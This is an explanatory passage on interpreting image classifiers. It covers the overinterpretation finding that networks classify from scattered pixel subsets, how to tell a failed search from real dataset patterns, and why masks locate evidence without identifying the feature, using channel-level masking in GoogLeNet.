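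On CIFAR-10, the networks needed on average less than 5% of an image's pixels to classify it with at least 99% confidence. Most of these sets of pixels were scattered dots in which people could not make out the object. The networks' confidence was on average 0.012 to 0.035 higher on 5% of the pixels than on the full images. On ImageNet, the selected pixels often lay along the border of the picture. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to a person.

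One reading is that the search failed. It chose each set of pixels from an enormous number of possibilities, and an image with 95% of its pixels blanked out is far off-distribution, so the chosen pixels could be an adversarial mask. The 5% sets chosen for one ResNet18 also transferred poorly to another trained on the same data from a different random start, with accuracy falling from 94.8% to 25.8%. For one network, the pixels clustered at the bottom border because of how the search broke ties.

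The other interpretation is that the search is correct and the model really does rely on these dots. The selected pixels keep their original values. To test whether they contain real information, Carter and colleagues trained new classifiers on only the selected pixels, 5% of each CIFAR-10 image and 10% of each ImageNet image. The new classifiers were almost as accurate on the selected pixels of test images as ordinary classifiers are on whole images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the dots are valid statistical patterns in the datasets, which a network can learn and which ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal.

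The retraining result is impressive, but the positions of the chosen pixels may reveal the first network's prediction, because that prediction guided the choice. If a search kept pixels on the left whenever the network predicted "cat" and on the right whenever it predicted "dog", a new classifier could read the label from the positions alone, even if the pixel values were meaningless. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class in place of the true one, which prevents the search from correcting the first network's mistakes. But that network was usually right, so positions that reveal its prediction would usually reveal the true class too. Keeping the positions and scrambling the values would show how much information the values add.

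On both readings, the network gives a confident answer when only these pixels remain. This is a real and troubling finding, even if people can't recognise the object from so little of the image. But the network may not rely on the same pixels when the whole photograph is visible. One could test this by removing them from the full image, or by switching off the channels that support the original prediction and checking whether the pixels alone still produce the same answer.

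The result also changes how we should read smooth masks, because a search that can only return compact regions will never return scattered dots, even if the network depends on them. Requiring smoothness protects against adversarial masks, but that protection depends partly on the assumption that the classifier uses the kind of region a person would point to.

### A location is not a feature

Suppose a search has found the right region and the masked image uses the original computation. We would still know only where the evidence is. A mask over a tiger's flank fits a classifier that relies on the orange colour, the stripes or the outline of the body. These classifiers respond differently to edits that change one property at a time:

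| Edit to the flank | Classifier that uses colour | Classifier that uses stripes | Classifier that uses the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with plain grey | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
| Remove only the colour | Score falls | No change | No change |
| Remove only the stripes | No change | Score falls | No change |
| Change only the outline | No change | No change | Score falls |

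A mask search makes only the edit in the top row, which can't distinguish the three properties. A sharper mask doesn't help, because all three are in the same place.

To get closer to the features the model uses, Fong and colleagues applied the mask inside the network. In a GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels, they gave the mask one value per channel, which keeps or removes that channel everywhere in the image. The search finds the fewest channels that preserve the original logit, and in one example 25 were enough. To see what the chosen channels respond to, they generated a picture that activates them strongly and compared it with one generated from all the channels. They also averaged the masks over all images of a class to find the channels that matter most for it.

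This comes closer to naming a feature, but a person still has to interpret the generated pictures, and one channel may respond to several unrelated things. A list of channels also doesn't show how the network combines them. If the list contains channels for stripes and for orange, the network may need both, or either may be enough. Finding out which requires switching off each channel alone and then both together.
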